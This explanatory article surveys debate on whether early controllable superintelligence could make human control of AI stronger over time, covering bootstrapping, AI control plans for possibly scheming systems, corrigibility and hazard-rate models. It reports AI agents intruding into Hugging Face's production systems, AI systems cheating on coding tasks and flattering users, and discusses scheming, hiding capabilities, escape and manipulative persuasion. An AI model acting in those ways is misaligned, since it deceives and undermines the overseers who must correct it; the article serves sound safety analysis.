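# Could an early, controllable superintelligence make human control stronger over time?

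## What it means for human control to strengthen or weaken itself

A superintelligence is an AI system that far outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Nobody has built one, and researchers disagree about whether people could control it. If they could, at least at first, they might ask it to help keep the next, more capable system obedient too. It might write software with a proof of correctness, design tamper-resistant chips, carry out safety research, or advise governments on laws and treaties. Researchers dispute whether such help would make each later system easier to control or leave people increasingly dependent on machines they cannot check.

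The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good (1966), who reasoned that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design machines better than itself. He concluded that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". But people could rely on what the machine told them about controlling it only if it was already docile.

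### The terms

Human control means people's ability to direct, correct and stop AI systems, even against the systems' own tendencies. An AI that does what people like is not under human control if nobody could stop it from doing otherwise. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, defines loss of control more narrowly in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He reserves the phrase for a world in which AI systems resist shutdown, deceive people or seize resources, without their users or designers intending it, until they are the dominant actors on the planet. His definition excludes voluntary transfers of power. In the wider sense used here, people also lose control if they hand over so much power that they can no longer correct or stop the systems, even if no system ever misbehaves.

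Bootstrapping is the use of AI systems that people trust to a limited degree to develop ways of trusting or controlling more capable ones. This was the plan of OpenAI's former Superalignment team. Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to behave as their makers intend, and the team aimed, as Carlsmith recounts in a later essay of the series, to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then use its help to align superintelligence step by step. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on that research at OpenAI, describes the steps in *Superalignment*, a chapter of Situational Awareness. Researchers first align systems somewhat smarter than themselves. Much then depends on whether they can be confident that they can trust those systems. If they are, they use them to automate alignment research and use the results to align vastly superhuman systems.

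Hardening means making software, hardware, institutions or people more resistant to attack, error and manipulation, without changing the AI's motives. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith suggests using AI labour to secure the world's software, watch for AI systems operating without permission, detect manipulative persuasion, and develop cheap diagnostics and vaccines for engineered diseases. Hardening also helps against dangerous systems built by careless competitors.

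A system's trusted base is the set of parts that must work correctly for its guarantees to hold, and that nothing else in the system checks. If an AI writes a program and a second program tests it, the trusted base includes the testing program, the chip it runs on, and any assumptions about what to look for made by the people who commissioned the test. Bootstrapping can shrink this base by adding checks on work that people previously had to trust the builder to get right, but it can also enlarge the base if the AI supplies new parts that everyone relies on and nobody examines.

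The control margin is the gap between what the controls can withstand and what the controlled systems can do. The nearest published idea is a toy model by Carlsmith, who gives each AI developer a "capability frontier" (the most powerful systems it has built or deployed) and a "safety range" (the most powerful systems it could build or deploy safely). The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Both can move, so better controls do not by themselves mean stronger control. If a laboratory's defences double in strength while its systems become four times as good at defeating them, the laboratory is worse off. A developer whose frontier passes its safety range can also endanger people who depend on other developers.

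### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that people can control superintelligence may mean that they can build the first such system and still direct, correct and stop it. It may instead mean that they can keep control through all the systems that follow. A third possible meaning, and the only one that describes self-reinforcing control, is that control becomes easier to keep because exercising it now lowers the chance of losing it later.

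A sea dyke shows how the claims differ. Villagers may build one, and their descendants may maintain it for centuries with the same labour every year, so they keep control but the task gets no easier. If they also set brushwood fences on the seaward side, silt settles behind the fences, the foreshore rises, and the waves reach the dyke with less force. The protection then strengthens itself. But keeping the sea out can also make the task harder, because farmers tend to drain the land behind a dyke, and drained peat shrinks and sinks. After some generations, the same dyke has to protect much lower ground.

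Carlsmith, one of the best-known advocates of using AI to make AI safer, defines "solving" the alignment problem as getting safe access to the main benefits of a superintelligence. This does not require what he calls near-term safety (no loss of control in, say, the first few decades after the first superintelligences) or permanent safety. He is also wary of aiming for permanent safety, which seems to him an attempt to control the future too tightly. He thinks that people who had solved the problem in his sense could ask their superintelligent AIs for help with these harder goals, though he allows that the AIs might report that they cannot find a safe way to build anything more capable. So he claims that the first step would put people in a better position for the next one, but not that the steps would get easier.

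*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a formal model that similarly distinguishes whether alignment emerges, whether it persists, and whether there is enough of it for humans to survive. The model treats AI systems as lineages that compete for computing resources. An aligned system uses some of its resources to serve humans, while a self-directed one uses everything to copy itself, so helping humans leaves a system with less for copying. Helping can still be an advantage, because systems that share the same technology tend to fail together, and humans may choose to restore the ones that have been useful to them. This stops working if humans are too poor at telling aligned systems from self-directed ones, or if the systems become good enough at restoring themselves.

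The feedback loop in this model can work for or against humans. A larger human population can restore more systems, which makes alignment more worthwhile for the AI lineages, and that benefits humans. When humans decline, they can restore fewer systems, alignment becomes less worthwhile, and the decline may speed up. Lo and Zhao also examine direct restrictions on which systems people allow to spread. Restrictions can establish alignment, but it erodes after they end unless human responses continue to reward it, and harsh penalties combined with imperfect evaluation can favour systems that only look compliant. These results are theoretical, not based on measurements of real AI populations, and they depend on treating human help as the thing AI lineages compete for. In the model, an initial success under human control can be followed by either stronger or weaker control.

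### A minimal model

Divide the future into periods, perhaps one for each generation of AI systems. Let h(t) be the chance that people lose control for good in period t, given that they have kept it until then. The chance that they never lose it is the product

(1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × …

When every h(t) is less than 1, this product stays above zero only if the h(t) add up to a finite number.

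If the risk of losing control is a constant 1% per period, the chance of still being in control after 200 periods is 0.99^200, or about 13%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If the risk instead starts five times as high, at 5%, but halves every period, the risks add up to only 10%, and the chance of keeping control forever is about 90%.

*Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) helps show why by converting an endless series of shrinking risks into the number of periods at the starting risk that would do the same damage. For a risk that halves each period, that number is about two, so if the risk starts at 5%, an infinite future carries no more risk than two periods at 5%. The paper's own example is data stored on hard drives. If each drive has a 50% chance of failing in a given year, and the owner replaces failed drives and adds one more copy every year, the data have about a 29% chance of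 lasting for ever. That figure holds only if the drives fail independently. If there is also a fixed yearly chance, however small, of an event that destroys all the copies at once, the chance of lasting for ever drops to zero. Extra safeguards on an AI system face the same limit if they all share a weakness.

For people to keep control for ever, the risk of losing it must fall quickly enough. If the risk is 5% in the first period, half of that first figure in the second, a third of it in the third and so on, the risks add up to infinity and people eventually lose control, though it may take an extremely long time. But "for ever" is a stricter standard than most people need. A constant risk of one in 100,000 per period leaves a 99.8% chance of control after 200 periods, even without self-reinforcement. Self-reinforcement matters most if the early risk is substantial, as most participants in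 this debate believe it is.

The function h(t) must also refer to losses that people cannot reverse. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation took part in an intrusion into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. That was a failure of control over those agents, but not the permanent loss that the model counts. Such an episode could even lower later values of h(t) if people learn from it.

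People disagree about what would make h(t) fall, though nobody disputes the arithmetic. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) address the same problem in a model of catastrophe from technology in general, where long-run survival is possible only if total risk over all time is finite. They concede to one critic that writers have mostly asserted, rather than defended, the hope that humanity is in a dangerous period that will give way to safety. Their own defence is that as people grow richer, they value further consumption less and their future more, so they give up more consumption for safety. In the discussion under a forum post, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one participant objected that the result of Aschenbrenner's model came from assuming that safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast.

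The objection is especially strong for superintelligence, because wealth may make people willing to pay for control without making control something they can buy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model a society that automatically becomes safer if it holds consumption steady while technology advances, because the equations assume that safety spending is more powerful than the dangers it addresses. They also show that the outcome is fragile when safety measures do not respond to the danger. Suppose protective measures cut risk in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while technology raises it. If technology advances slightly more slowly than in proportion to time, total risk stays finite, but if it advances slightly faster, the same protective measures leave catastrophe certain in the long run. Control measures can likewise improve every year and still fail to prevent an eventual loss of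 control.

### Checking an answer and finding one

Most proposals for making h(t) fall rely on the fact that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to solve, but a child can check a finished grid in a few minutes by making sure that each row, column and box contains the digits one to nine and that the printed clues are unchanged. The check is equally reliable no matter how intelligent or dishonest the solver is, even if it is a machine trying to take over the world.

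Bootstrapping needs work that people can check without trusting whoever did it. If all superintelligent work could be checked this way, as a sudoku solution can, people could use the products of a system they did not trust, and the system would no longer be part of the trusted base. Aschenbrenner relies on some of this in Situational Awareness. He says that writing a paper takes him months or years, while judging whether someone else's is any good takes only a couple of hours. But he adds that catching fraud may take longer, and that this advantage has limits, since the early language models GPT-2 and even GPT-3 could not reliably have detected bad behaviour by the much stronger GPT-4.

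Suppose a government asks a superintelligence for a policy on who should own and run the country's power stations over the next fifty years, and asks its own officials to check the answer. The officials can check the arithmetic but not whether the policy is wise, because that depends on future inventions, how people will respond, and what later generations will want. Waiting fifty years would settle some of this, but too late to be useful. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, by the AI researcher Jason Wei, gives a simpler example. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli in a sentence, but testing it would take years. When checking is this slow, the officials rely on the adviser's reasoning and reputation. If the adviser is much cleverer than they are and wants a particular answer, it can also choose the arguments most likely to persuade them.

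Many tasks lie between these two, and Wei points out that work done beforehand can make some of them easier to check. An answer key does this for a mathematics problem, and a thorough set of tests does it for code. Formal proof, in which a machine checks that a program meets an exact written statement of its requirements, is the most ambitious attempt of this kind. Much of the case for self-reinforcing control depends on how many important tasks people can make easy to check, like the sudoku, and whether they can do so faster than AI systems take on work that is hard to check, like the fifty-year policy.

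### The main positions

Some researchers hold that people can strengthen control over time by using each system that is safe enough to help build the controls for the next. Carlsmith describes the hope as a safety feedback loop that outpaces or restrains the loop by which AI speeds up its own development. On this view, the work of controlled systems lowers h(t). These systems need not fully share human values, but Carlsmith thinks they do need to be willing to keep their successors correctable, which is part of what researchers call corrigibility.

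Others answer that the ratchet is circular. People want the helper's work because they cannot yet tell whether systems like it are trustworthy, but the value of that work depends on the helper being trustworthy. Aschenbrenner, though optimistic, raises this worry in Situational Awareness, asking how researchers who were unsure whether their AI systems were aligned would know that the systems were being honest about alignment science. The main danger here is that people will believe h(t) is falling based on evidence from the systems in doubt, more than that h(t) will stay high.

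A different camp thinks that human control can grow, but only if developers restrain AI capabilities while it catches up. Carlsmith reports that the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence, would have humanity halt frontier development and leave the alignment problem to people with enhanced minds. He is more hopeful about AI labour, but he also wants developers to be able to hold back, and he devotes an essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, to capability restraint. Restraint appeals because, if defences improve slowly, the surest way to widen the control margin is to stop capabilities from advancing.

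The remaining position is that the ratchet may work, but the wrong people might control it. Human control over AI is always control by particular humans, and a dictator whose AI systems can never disobey is free of an ordinary check on dictators, which is that subordinates can refuse orders. In an appendix, Carlsmith imagines cases in which the future would go better if the AI systems disobeyed. He adds that the systems' own interests may matter morally, in which case perfecting ways to confine and alter them could be a serious wrong. h(t) reflects neither concern, because it measures only whether people keep control and would fall just as fast under a tyrant.

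## The case for spending early AI labour on stronger control

Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* (2025) is the main statement of the optimistic case. The case rests on three abilities that he calls security factors. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect AI development when safety requires it.

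Carlsmith compares the situation to exploring a dark cave that is partly covered in toxic slime, which gives off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, but the slime is hard to see and their torch is weak. The lamp represents safety progress, the torch represents risk evaluation, and the explorers' ability to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead represents capability restraint. The lamp is little use if the explorers cannot see the slime, and even those who see it are in danger if their companions are pushing them from behind.

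He argues that AI labour can strengthen all three factors, and that developers and governments should deliberately direct a large share of it there.

### Two feedback loops

In the capabilities loop, AI systems do research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the research faster. In the safety loop, people use a capable system they can safely access to strengthen the security factors. Stronger security factors let them safely access a more capable system, which they use to strengthen those factors further. The safety loop has to outpace or restrain the capabilities loop at every stage up to superintelligence.

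In a talk at Anthropic in April 2025, published as *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he describes what happens if only the capabilities loop runs. Huge numbers of fast AI researchers advance capabilities while a few slow humans work on making the results safe. Suppose a laboratory's human staff would need six years to learn how to make its next generation of systems safe, but AI labour lets the laboratory build that generation in one. Somebody must then keep a finished and very valuable product out of use for five years. If AI labour also makes the safety research three times faster, the wait shrinks to one year, and if the research goes six times faster, there is no wait.

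The two loops are similar, but each turn of the safety loop depends on people having safe access to the current system. If they wrongly believe they have it, the next turn starts from that mistake. Some critics deny that any such safety loop exists.

### What the argument has to assume

The case needs five premises:

1. AI systems will do most of the research, on safety as well as on capabilities.
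2. Safety work can use their labour about as well as capabilities work can.
3. For some period, AI systems will be able to help greatly with safety but unable to disempower humanity.
4. Developers will spend enough of the labour on safety during that period.
5. The results will still protect people when more capable systems arrive.

Few people in this debate dispute that AI will do most of the research if progress continues. According to Lermen's *Where does the race to automate AI research end?*, OpenAI and Anthropic both describe the automation of AI research as imminent. Lermen thinks it could end in disaster. But one argument for using AI labour does not depend on haste. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* compares two routes to a safe superintelligence. In the first, humans do all the alignment research. In the second, they start by building an "alignment MVP" (minimum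 viable product, Jan Leike's term), which is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. A safe superintelligence would meet that description, so building the alignment MVP cannot be harder than building the superintelligence. And if humans could finish the job alone, they could also finish it with extra help. So if the first route is feasible, the second is too, and the second may be feasible even if humans could not succeed alone.

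The logic is sound, but its comparison of the routes applies only to people who have a safe helper, and a developer may be unable to tell whether it has one. People would also still need to check the work of an alignment MVP. Carlsmith distinguishes it from a "hand-off", in which humans no longer play any meaningful part in ensuring that the research is safe or good. Once AI does most of the research, human attention becomes scarce, so much depends on whether people can still audit what AI builds.

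The claim that safety work can use AI labour as effectively as capabilities work can is more contentious. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the same faults in AI systems harm both kinds of work. AI systems already cheat on the coding tasks that capabilities research depends on, and a system that flatters its users could endorse a company's bad plan for building advanced AI as readily as a bad plan for making it safe. These faults should therefore slow the capabilities loop too, and companies have strong commercial reasons to fix them. Unlike biologists and neuroscientists, alignment researchers can also run experiments quickly and read or alter any part of the model they are studying.

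However, capabilities researchers can often judge their work by whether a score went up, while much of safety research has no measure that simple. Carlsmith thinks a lot of safety research resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But people can judge other parts, such as an overall argument that a new kind of system will be safe, only by thinking and arguing about them, and he considers the human record there fairly weak. Accepting a bad safety result can also do more harm than a failed capabilities experiment, which can be rerun, because the company may then build a system that is scheming against it. Lermen expects automation to speed up capabilities more than alignment.

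AI labour does not have to be as productive in safety as in capabilities. If an hour of it achieves half as much in safety, a developer can assign twice as many hours to safety. But extra hours do not help if nobody can distinguish good safety work from bad. So the premise depends on whether people can trust the safety evidence that AI produces, and whether AI checkers catch the errors that AI builders make.

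### The sweet spot

Carlsmith calls the period in the third premise the "AI for AI safety sweet spot". During this period, AI systems are "capable enough to be radically useful for safety" but cannot take over the world given the countermeasures in place. The upper limit of this range of capability can move because it depends on those countermeasures. A system that could seize control of poorly secured data centres might fail against well-secured ones, so early work on security could widen the range for later systems. How much it widens depends on whether people can harden defences as fast as capabilities grow.

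There is some reason to expect a stage at which AI can do useful alignment research but cannot yet cause a loss of human control. Carlsmith expects that any AI able to cause such a loss could also do alignment research at the level of top human experts, and he points out that rogue systems would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for themselves. So the research ability should arrive no later than the ability to cause a loss of control. But it might not arrive earlier, and even if it does, people may not be able to get honest work out of the system.

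He has met people who believe that any AI capable of serious science at the level of the best humans would scheme by default, a view he labels "if science then scheming". If they are right, the zone may be nearly empty for the task that matters most to his plan. He replied in April 2025 that the first systems able to automate alignment research might resemble those of the time if they came soon, and that he thought it quite unlikely that those systems were scheming. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion makes the countermeasures look less dependable than his plan requires, though it does not by itself prove that the agents had a hidden long-term aim.

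*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) raises a different doubt, arguing that there will be no temporal gap before companies deploy powerful AI agents at scale. Frontier systems have uneven abilities, industries will adopt them at different speeds, and many competing actors are developing them. So a system might be a mediocre safety researcher but a formidable hacker, or one company could be in the sweet spot when a rival has already left it.

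Carlsmith presents the zone as an especially important place to slow down, and does not claim that it will last long if developers simply pass through it. A plan for using it can be pieced together from his later essays. Developers first make sure that the systems cannot do catastrophic harm even if they are schemers. For alignment research, this means checking the output closely enough to catch sabotage, making it hard for the systems to hide their full ability, and closing off other dangerous options, such as escaping or manipulating the staff. Developers then use the labour for experimental research, where checking is easiest, and above all for finding ways to detect and prevent scheming, so that they can soon stop relying on systems they suspect. The results should then help them judge more conceptual research. They move to a higher level of capability only after that, and Carlsmith argues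 in his essay on restraint that the same rules should apply again there. He finds using possible schemers frightening, and says that developers who see themselves heading that way should first look for another plan.

Other developers limit how long anyone can stay in the sweet spot. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and a project with a hundredth would need about four and a half. Progress might slow during a pause, since fewer people would be working on capabilities, or speed up if AI had automated the research. Carlsmith guesses that a large coalition of countries that controlled computing power could prevent anyone from building world-ending systems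 for at least a few years, but he is much less hopeful that it could do so for decades.

### Where the labour would go

Alignment research is the centre of the plan, but Carlsmith thinks it is also the hardest part to check. He worries less about evaluating AI labour in several other areas, including forecasting, cybersecurity and the design of chips that report how people use them. AI labour could still be valuable in these areas even if it proved disappointing at alignment.

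AI labour could find and repair flaws in existing software. Carlsmith also lists as a milestone a new ability to verify the safety properties of AI systems by formal proof. AI systems could monitor other AI systems at a speed and scale no human staff could match. Better forecasting would strengthen risk evaluation, because developers would learn earlier which capabilities were coming and how dangerous they might be. Tools that detect manipulative persuasion would help protect the people who have to act on those forecasts.

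The most ambitious uses concern bargaining between rival states. AI could help negotiators find terms that both sides prefer to a race, and then help each side check that the other is complying. The technical measures Carlsmith mentions include chips that reveal their location, chips that connect only to approved partners, and records that show what kind of training a data centre has carried out.

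He also describes a problem that such hardware would not solve. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will build a more powerful system until an international body has examined the evidence that it is safe. That evidence may contain the builder's most valuable secrets, and each government would expect the other to have spies among the inspectors. Carlsmith suggests that AI-assisted evaluation might help. An AI inspector could perhaps read the secret material, report only its verdict and then be erased. The treaty would then depend on both governments trusting the inspector.

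Better tools do not make people willing to use them. Carlsmith concedes that if governments could already halt AI development and lack only the political will, it is unclear how much AI labour alone would help. The case also assumes that developers will be willing to devote enough of that labour to safety. Carlsmith thinks people can still influence how much they devote, but says he has no clever answer to the danger that companies will give safety too little time, money, staff or computing power. A company that believes its rivals are close behind has a reason to put its AI researchers on capabilities. Advocates of restraint press this point hardest, since they doubt that control can grow at all unless capability development is delayed.

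### Whether the gains last

Some results of early AI labour would stay useful. Once engineers have removed a flaw from a power station's software, for example, even a cleverer attacker cannot exploit it. Other results may stop working as AI systems improve. A monitor that reliably catches misbehaviour by today's systems may miss a successor's subtler methods, and Carlsmith expects superintelligence to bring difficulties that do not arise with systems at the level of human experts. His plan allows for this by having developers use each generation of AI to renew the controls for the next.

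Renewing safeguards for each new AI system can keep people in control, but it does not make control easier to keep. If every gain expired with the system it was designed for, people would have to repeat the work for each new system, and the work would get harder as systems became more capable. For control to grow stronger over time, some gains must carry over from one system to the next. Those that might carry over are proofs that hold however intelligent the attacker is, hardware limits that a more capable system cannot evade, institutions that outlive their founders, and obedience that one system can pass on to the system it helps to build.

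### Pivotal acts and defensive acceleration

An older plan also begins by gaining control of one powerful AI. The AI's builders would use it for a "pivotal act", a single intervention that drastically improves humanity's chances, perhaps by preventing anyone else from building a dangerous system. In a remark that Carlsmith quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says he would accept a powerful AI that carried out such an act with "less than fifty percent chance of killing more than one billion people".

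Carlsmith describes such plans as a generalised version of the strategy of first gaining safe access to future AI labour, but he objects to thinking in terms of a pivotal act. He argues that this tends to assume the world is doomed unless somebody saves it, which he does not take for granted. He also argues that focusing on one act can mislead people about what kind of improvement they need and how hard it is to get. His own plan consists of many partial improvements by many actors, so one failure need not be fatal. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* likewise rejects the hope that an AI scientist will discover one brilliant idea, and recommends several imperfect layers of defence. Advocates of a pivotal act can answer that many small improvements would not stop the race, and that a sufficiently capable system built by the least careful competitor would defeat all of them.

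Defensive acceleration, proposed by Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, is closer to Carlsmith's plan. Buterin wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as secure software and protection against epidemics, and prefers those that do not concentrate power. Much of Carlsmith's hardening would qualify. But defensive acceleration is mainly about the balance between attackers and defenders in the world at large, whereas Carlsmith also wants AI labour to shape the motives of AI systems and to make it possible to stop building them. Stopping is the hardest part to reconcile with Buterin's preference for spreading power. Carlsmith says his most salient worry about restraint is the concentration of power, especially where one country enforces restraint by military dominance.

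### A developer's version

Google DeepMind has published a similar but more guarded plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that automated research will set off a runaway loop of faster AI progress, leaving people little time to notice problems. They say their approach may therefore involve AI doing more of the safety work. They did not design it mainly to produce an AI that can do safety research, but they think developers could adapt it for that. They also plan to use AI to supervise AI, because supervision becomes harder as the gap between overseer and system widens, and to harden society's defences, for example by rapidly patching critical infrastructure.

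Shah and colleagues assume what they call approximate continuity, meaning that general capability will not make large, sudden jumps so long as inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually, though progress may still be very fast in calendar time. Developers could then test their methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next. This would let them prepare for the next several increases in scale without needing defences that would hold against arbitrarily capable AI. The plan by Shah and colleagues covers systems that match or exceed the top one per cent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to future work, some of which they say AI systems may do.

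## The claim that obedient systems build more obedient successors

Proofs, tamper-resistant chips and laws would constrain AI systems from outside, but human control might also strengthen through the systems' own preferences. An AI that accepts correction may prefer to build successors that accept it more fully, and those successors may do the same. If so, developers would not have to get the first system exactly right, because later generations would repair its faults.

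The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made this argument in *Corrigibility* (2017). Corrigibility usually means an AI's disposition to accept and assist correction, modification and shutdown. Christiano uses the word more broadly, for an AI that also keeps its overseers informed, helps them find out whether they built the right system, and helps them stay in control of their resources.

An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences. If an AI has learned a distorted version of its overseer's preferences, its successors will probably keep the distortion or add to it. Christiano argues that a corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know those preferences only roughly, but it can still know that the overseer wants it to understand them better. For example, a digital secretary might wrongly believe that its employer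 likes early meetings. If the secretary simply values early meetings, it will build a successor that books them too, but if it values doing what the employer wants, it will build a successor that is better at learning what that is, and the mistake will probably disappear.

Christiano calls this a "broad basin of attraction". On his view, the first system does not have to be perfectly corrigible, because any system that starts close enough would tend to become more so. He compares a series of corrigible systems to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, who is much safer than someone on a balance beam.

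Christiano does not expect this of every obedient AI. If an AI shares its overseer's long-term goals and accepts correction only as a means to them, even a slight difference between its goals and the overseer's makes it an adversary. He prefers what he calls an act-based agent, which follows the overseer's short-term preferences, including the preference that it stay corrigible. Such an agent turns off when the overseer presses the off button because the overseer wants it off. He thinks an AI can learn to be corrigible without a detailed model of human values, since it is easy to predict that people do not want their machines to lie to them, and a smarter AI should predict this better.

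Christiano concedes that some small changes to a mind would still make it stop being corrigible, and that an AI that learns corrigibility in training may not apply it reliably in new situations. In 2017 he thought researchers could already write code reasonably likely to solve the problem, "though not knowably".

### Chains of AIs

An older proposal, Stuart Armstrong's *Chaining God* (2008), relies on each AI to vouch for the next. It imagines an AI far beyond human understanding, connected to people by a chain of gradually less intelligent systems. The AI and the systems in the chain would check at each step whether the top AI was trustworthy. The top AI would work out what would happen if it adopted a given moral code, and people would judge whether they could accept the result. Armstrong thought this suited people because they are hopeless at predicting the consequences of some decisions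 but good at judging those consequences.

According to the wiki entry *AGI chaining*, developers could improve each AI only as far as the AI below it could still understand the result, and the chain would learn only from the values people hold now. Armstrong accepted that the outcome would probably fall well short of the best possible future. Each system in his chain must also be able to judge a cleverer one. A system can prove only so much about a cleverer successor, so people at the bottom of the chain would have to rely partly on each AI's assessment of the next.

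Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, developed a modern version of this claim in *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* (2025). Passing the buck is much the same as Carlsmith's hand-off. Staff might still have to approve each release, but if the agents completed ten thousand four-hour research tasks a day, their approval would be a formality.

Clymer asks whether the agents would do this work at least as safely as the people they replace. They would need to be more trustworthy than those people, and more capable at everything the work requires. He calls a system trustworthy if its behaviour in tests is representative of its later behaviour in every way that matters for safety. He expects trustworthiness to be much harder to establish than capability, because an AI might behave well in order to pass the tests.

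Clymer then argues by induction. He assumes that the first agents are as safe as human researchers and are not faking it. Part of behaving safely is trying to stay safe, so these agents would question one another, look for signs of deception, and devise harder tests as their work becomes more complex. If they preserve their own safety as well as human overseers would, the next generation starts out equally safe and can do the same. Clymer compares the agents' safety to a ball in a bowl. Each increase in capability nudges the ball, and it rolls back as the agents find and repair the damage. A large enough nudge would send it over the rim, so the increases have to be small. The agents also must not all become unsafe at the same time, as identical copies might if a persuasive philosophical argument spread among them.

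Clymer says he does not know whether the ball-in-bowl analogy holds, but he argues that handing over would still be safer because AI agents could investigate the question as well as human researchers could. That is enough for a developer choosing between human and AI overseers at a given time, but it does not show that control gets easier over time. If human overseers would let each generation drift further from what people want, agents that were only as good as those overseers would too.

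Eliezer Yudkowsky challenged Clymer in the discussion below the post, and Clymer used him in an example. An AI that faithfully simulated Yudkowsky working for three months would build and check one that simulated six months of his work, which would build one for twelve, and so on up to many decades. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the people at the start would not control the later simulations, which would be fully able to do something else. The chain would instead give those people justified trust in the later simulations.

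Under Clymer's reply, humans would not have full control, because people at the end of the chain could stop the systems only if the systems were willing to stop. Their control would then depend on whether each system builds a successor that is also willing to stop.

### A toy model of inherited error

Let m(n) be the misalignment of generation n, on a scale where 0 is a perfectly corrigible AI and 1 is an AI that people can no longer correct. Each generation passes on k times its own misalignment, and the process of building a new system adds a fresh error, d:

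m(n+1) = k × m(n) + d

The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. With k = 0.5 and d = 0.02, misalignment settles at 0.04 wherever it starts, because halving 0.04 and adding 0.02 gives 0.04 again. With k = 1.1 and no fresh errors (d = 0), a misalignment of 0.01 grows to about 0.07 after 20 generations and exceeds 1 after 50. Christiano's claim that there is a basin amounts to saying that k is below 1 for systems that start out corrigible enough.

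Even if he is right, control does not automatically strengthen. A series of systems that settles at 0.04 is stable, but if that level of misalignment carries the same risk of losing control in every generation, the risks add up without limit. For the risk to fall towards zero, d has to shrink as well. When k is below 1, the total misalignment over all generations is

(m(0) + the sum of all fresh errors) ÷ (1 − k)

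so it is finite only if the fresh errors add up to a finite amount. Obedient AIs might reduce d by making training more precise. Greater capability might increase it, because each new system would differ more from the ones that people had studied.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* comes closest to addressing this claim. Redwood, a non-profit that studies how to use untrusted AI safely, hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which each generation of AI makes the next more aligned, wise and competent. Corrigibility alone would not be enough, because a willing but foolish AI could still make a catastrophic decision about what to build next. Staying in the basin also takes research effort, which Redwood calls a tax and measures against the effort needed to reach a given level of capability. The tax could be negligible, or it could be ten times the effort spent on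 capabilities. Redwood expects that AIs will eventually find methods that make it small. If they did, control would become easier to keep.

Redwood is fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but unsure how hard it is to get into. It estimates that AIs with a good start would have perhaps a greater than 90% chance of managing the risks, even with only about a month's lead over other dangers. That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the analysis mostly assumes that developers have already ruled out scheming.

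### Whose preferences the AI serves

Ten years after proposing his chain, Armstrong argued against Christiano's position in *The limits of corrigibility* (2018). He imagined a valet helping an ageing billionaire decide which grandnephews should inherit his money. The valet can change the will by putting flattering or unflattering pictures on top when he fetches the family photograph albums, which is plainly manipulation. The case is harder if the billionaire asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity. Any way of teaching him will shape what he comes to value, and his present views are too vague to settle which way of teaching is right.

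An AI could learn to avoid lies and threats, but Armstrong argues that this achieves little if it can persuade anyone of anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. To judge whether such an AI had left its user in control, we would have to compare what the user now believes with what they should have come to believe. That comparison requires a theory of human values, which corrigibility was supposed to make unnecessary.

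Christiano answered in the comments that what matters is what the AI is trying to do. If he asked it what it hoped to achieve in a conversation and it admitted wanting to change his beliefs, he would tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI would comply. It could lie, but that would be a more brazen failure, and further questions would force it to tell more and more lies. Tests could therefore distinguish an AI that was behaving corrigibly from one that was elaborately deceiving him. Armstrong was not satisfied, because the valet could truthfully say that he was helping his master write his will to the best of his abilities.

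Another participant described an AI that never lies. It believes its user should hold a certain moral view, offers to explain the arguments on both sides, and answers every question honestly. But it gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument and is very good at explaining them, so the user ends up with a wrong belief, and no question he asks reveals the fault. Nothing then corrects the belief, because a corrigible AI serves the preferences its user has now. Christiano agreed that the basin forms around the current user and that the AI can move it. He considered this a separate and less urgent problem, and suggested that compulsory schooling and the decline of religion may have changed people's values more than AI will, though nobody chose the result.

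In the toy model, m(n) measures only how far an AI falls short of perfect corrigibility, so it can stay near zero while the overseer's values drift. The overseer could still stop the system, and human control would look secure by any measure of obedience, but the overseer might never want to use that control.

Wei Dai extended the point in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). An overseer and a corrigible AI together form a larger agent, which may have a distorted version of the values the overseer would hold on reflection. For example, powerful people often prefer advisers who confirm what they already think, and an obedient AI would preserve that preference. Concluding that such a pair is safe requires assuming that human values also have a basin of attraction, which would draw the pair towards better values. But if that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human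 values directly would benefit from it too, and corrigibility would lose much of its advantage.

One reply to Dai was that corrigibility at least avoids permanently locking in a mistaken guess about values. Dai doubted this, because overseers who do not want to hear objections can make their own mistakes permanent. Dai's arguments weaken the claim that corrigible AI leads to good outcomes more than they weaken the claim that it stays corrigible.

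### Faults that no test reveals

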